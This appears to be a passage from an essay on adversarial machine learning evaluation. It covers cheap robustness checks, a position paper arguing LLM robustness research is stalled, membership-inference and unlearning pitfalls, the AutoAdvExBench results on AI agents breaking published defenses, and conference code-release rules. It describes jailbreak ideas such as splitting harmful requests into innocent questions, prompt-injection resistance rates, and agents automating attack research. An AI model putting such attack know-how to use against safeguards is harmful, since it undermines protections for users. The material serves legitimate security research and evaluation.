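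Software may help with the sorting. *Auto-ART* describes a check to run before any full attack. It measures how well a network separates the classes internally and takes about a thirtieth of the time PGD does. The resulting ranking of models agrees fairly well with AutoAttack's (Kendall's τ of at least 0.81), with at least nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. A second check looks for gradient masking and was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure doesn't show how many masked models it missed, so a clean result doesn't justify skipping the full test.

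Re-evaluating only suspicious papers is efficient, but it can't show how common inflated claims are. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work has shown to be ineffective, but re-evaluators picked many of these because they looked weak or illustrated a particular idea. Estimating the overall rate would require a random sample. If 30 out of 50 randomly chosen claims were inflated, the estimate would be 60%, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. Re-evaluators would also have to publish the attacks that failed, or the record would include only the defenses that broke.

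### Is the field making any progress?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026) that language models have made all of this harder. They point out that research on image classifiers began with a deliberately simple problem. The attacker could make only tiny changes, each picture had one right answer, and gradients worked well for finding attacks. After ten years the problem is still largely unsolved, and many evaluations still lack rigor.

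None of these simplifications apply to language models. The obstacles Rando and colleagues list include unreliable judges, weak automated search and models that companies change without notice.

Some threat models allow the attacker to retrain the model. A defense against retraining must withstand changes to the model's weights, which often outnumber the input values by a thousand to one. The evaluator also has many more settings to get wrong.

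Rando and colleagues recommend that every paper state whether it aims to expose weaknesses in real systems or to understand robustness scientifically. Exposing weaknesses can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For scientific understanding, they want small, formal problems with exact limits, such as the pixel budget. If the field can't solve those, they see little hope for vaguer problems.

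Rando and colleagues also answer several opposing views. One is that the difficulty is a good sign, because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context. They reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. A third is that several layers of protection can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but object that outsiders can't test them properly if they are complex and secret.

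The most direct challenge to their title is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but say resistance to the worst attacks has "barely improved". Results from later in 2026 suggest this is too pessimistic, at least for prompt injection. Against Kurakin and colleagues' strongest adaptive attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 1% of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 66%.

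The same tests support the recommendation to study well-defined problems, because success in them did not depend on anyone's opinion of what is harmful.

### The same pattern in privacy and unlearning

Some defenses are meant to stop attackers from learning about a model's training data. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a paper that won an award at ICML in 2022. It claimed that a model could be both accurate and private if trained on a small synthetic dataset distilled from the real one. Carlini and others replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that a standard method for private training did better. They also found that the paper's proof assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove.

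Language models make privacy harder to test too. A common attack tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. Measuring its success requires texts from the training data and similar texts that were not in it. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so researchers often collect the second group after training. Rando and colleagues point out that the two groups may then differ in other ways, and an attack can appear to succeed when it is only detecting those differences.

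Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain data from a trained model. The goal is exact for a single record, where the model should be indistinguishable from one trained without that record. Developers of language models now want to remove whole subjects, such as bioweapons, while keeping related knowledge of biology. Rando and colleagues cite several studies in which a model stopped producing the information, but its silence did not reliably show that the information was gone from the weights.

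### AutoAdvExBench: can agents do the re-testing?

Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks was about fixed procedures. It did not cover AI agents that read a defense's code and write a new attack for it. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well agents can do this.

The researchers began with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to arXiv over ten years. They used a simple classifier and then GPT-4o to narrow these to 1,652 that might propose defenses. They then manually selected the 211 that had public code, leaving out near-duplicates such as minor variants of adversarial training. They could reproduce 46 of these papers, which yielded 51 "real-world" implementations. They added 24 homework-style defenses from a Google self-study course, which are published defenses rewritten to be short and easy to analyze.

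The agent receives the defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must return an altered version of each image within that budget. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy. Scoring is automatic and needs no judge. The table gives the results Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published at ICML in 2025.

| Attacker | Homework-style defenses broken | Real-world defenses broken |
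|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on the homework-style defenses, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones. An agent's results on tidy code are therefore a poor guide to its results on real research code.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, shows where attacks failed. The agent first had to get the defense running in a standard form, then make it differentiable, then attack it with one gradient step and finally with many. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defenses. The largest drop came at the first stage, before any attack. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

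Cost was not an obstacle. The models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, and a person may need days for a difficult one.

The percentages understate the agents' skill in one respect, because some of the defenses may be robust. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network has about 87% accuracy on clean inputs and 44% under AutoAttack, so it would narrowly count as unbroken even against an excellent attacker. Breaking 100% of the defenses is therefore not a realistic target.

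Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defenses or used poor settings, so breaking a defense in the benchmark does not necessarily refute the original paper's claims. Anyone who used an agent for re-evaluation would still have to confirm the result on the designers' own model.

These results come from old models. The newest in the results table of Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the attempts failed at working with unfamiliar code, and agents have since become much better at this, so 37% is probably well below what current models could achieve. Measuring the difference would require a new run. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents combined published attack methods into stronger ones, and argues that any new defense should have to withstand at least this kind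 of automated attack research.

Models can also help find suspicious claims. For the SABRE critique, Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and asked for one thing that suggested a flawed evaluation. In two tries, GPT-4 correctly identified two warning signs in SABRE's results. Carlini had told it which paragraph or figure to focus on, so this doesn't show that it would have found the problems unaided. SABRE's designers objected that language models get facts wrong and should not judge research. That is a good reason not to let a model reject papers, but a reviewer can check warnings like these in a minute.

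### What conferences could require

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that better reviewing can prevent such errors. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. But some errors take little time to find. A conference could require researchers who propose a defense to say whether anyone has broken the defenses they use as baselines, and to try the same attacks on their own defense. That rule would have exposed the problem with SABRE's use of ME-Net.

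Security conferences have different rules on releasing code. For its 2026 security conference, USENIX required researchers to share code and data when they submitted a paper, and it rejects even accepted papers that withhold them without a satisfactory reason. ACM CCS asked for an appendix that lists everything needed to evaluate the paper, including models, and justifies anything missing. IEEE S&P, which had accepted SABRE, only "strongly encouraged" sharing.

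Releasing trained models matters as much as releasing code. If Yang and colleagues had released the trained model for the best version of ME-Net, Tramèr and colleagues could have attacked it without needing ten years of processor time.

The released version also has to stay fixed. A GitHub page can change at any time, as SABRE's repeatedly did. The *Submission instructions* from secartifacts, written for researchers submitting to a security conference, therefore require a permanent link to an archive and don't accept GitHub. A conference could also treat the paper's claim as covering only the archived version, so that designers who change the defense would have to evaluate it again.

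Releasing a defense's code mainly makes it easier for others to find mistakes later, and doesn't guarantee that the reported robustness figure is right. At USENIX, checking that the code works and reproduces the results is optional. Even a successful check may only repeat the designers' own attack, and if that attack is weak, it will produce the same inflated figure.

Researchers who find mistakes now have a more prominent place to publish them. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, becomes an official part of NeurIPS for the first time in December 2026. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organizers acknowledge that the field's emphasis on novelty does not easily reward reproducibility studies, and they welcome failed reproductions as much as confirmations. The journal TMLR must accept each paper first. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* also welcomes automated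 methods for replicating research, but it limits the track to claims published in leading machine learning venues since 2025, so a new test of ME-Net or SABRE would not qualify.
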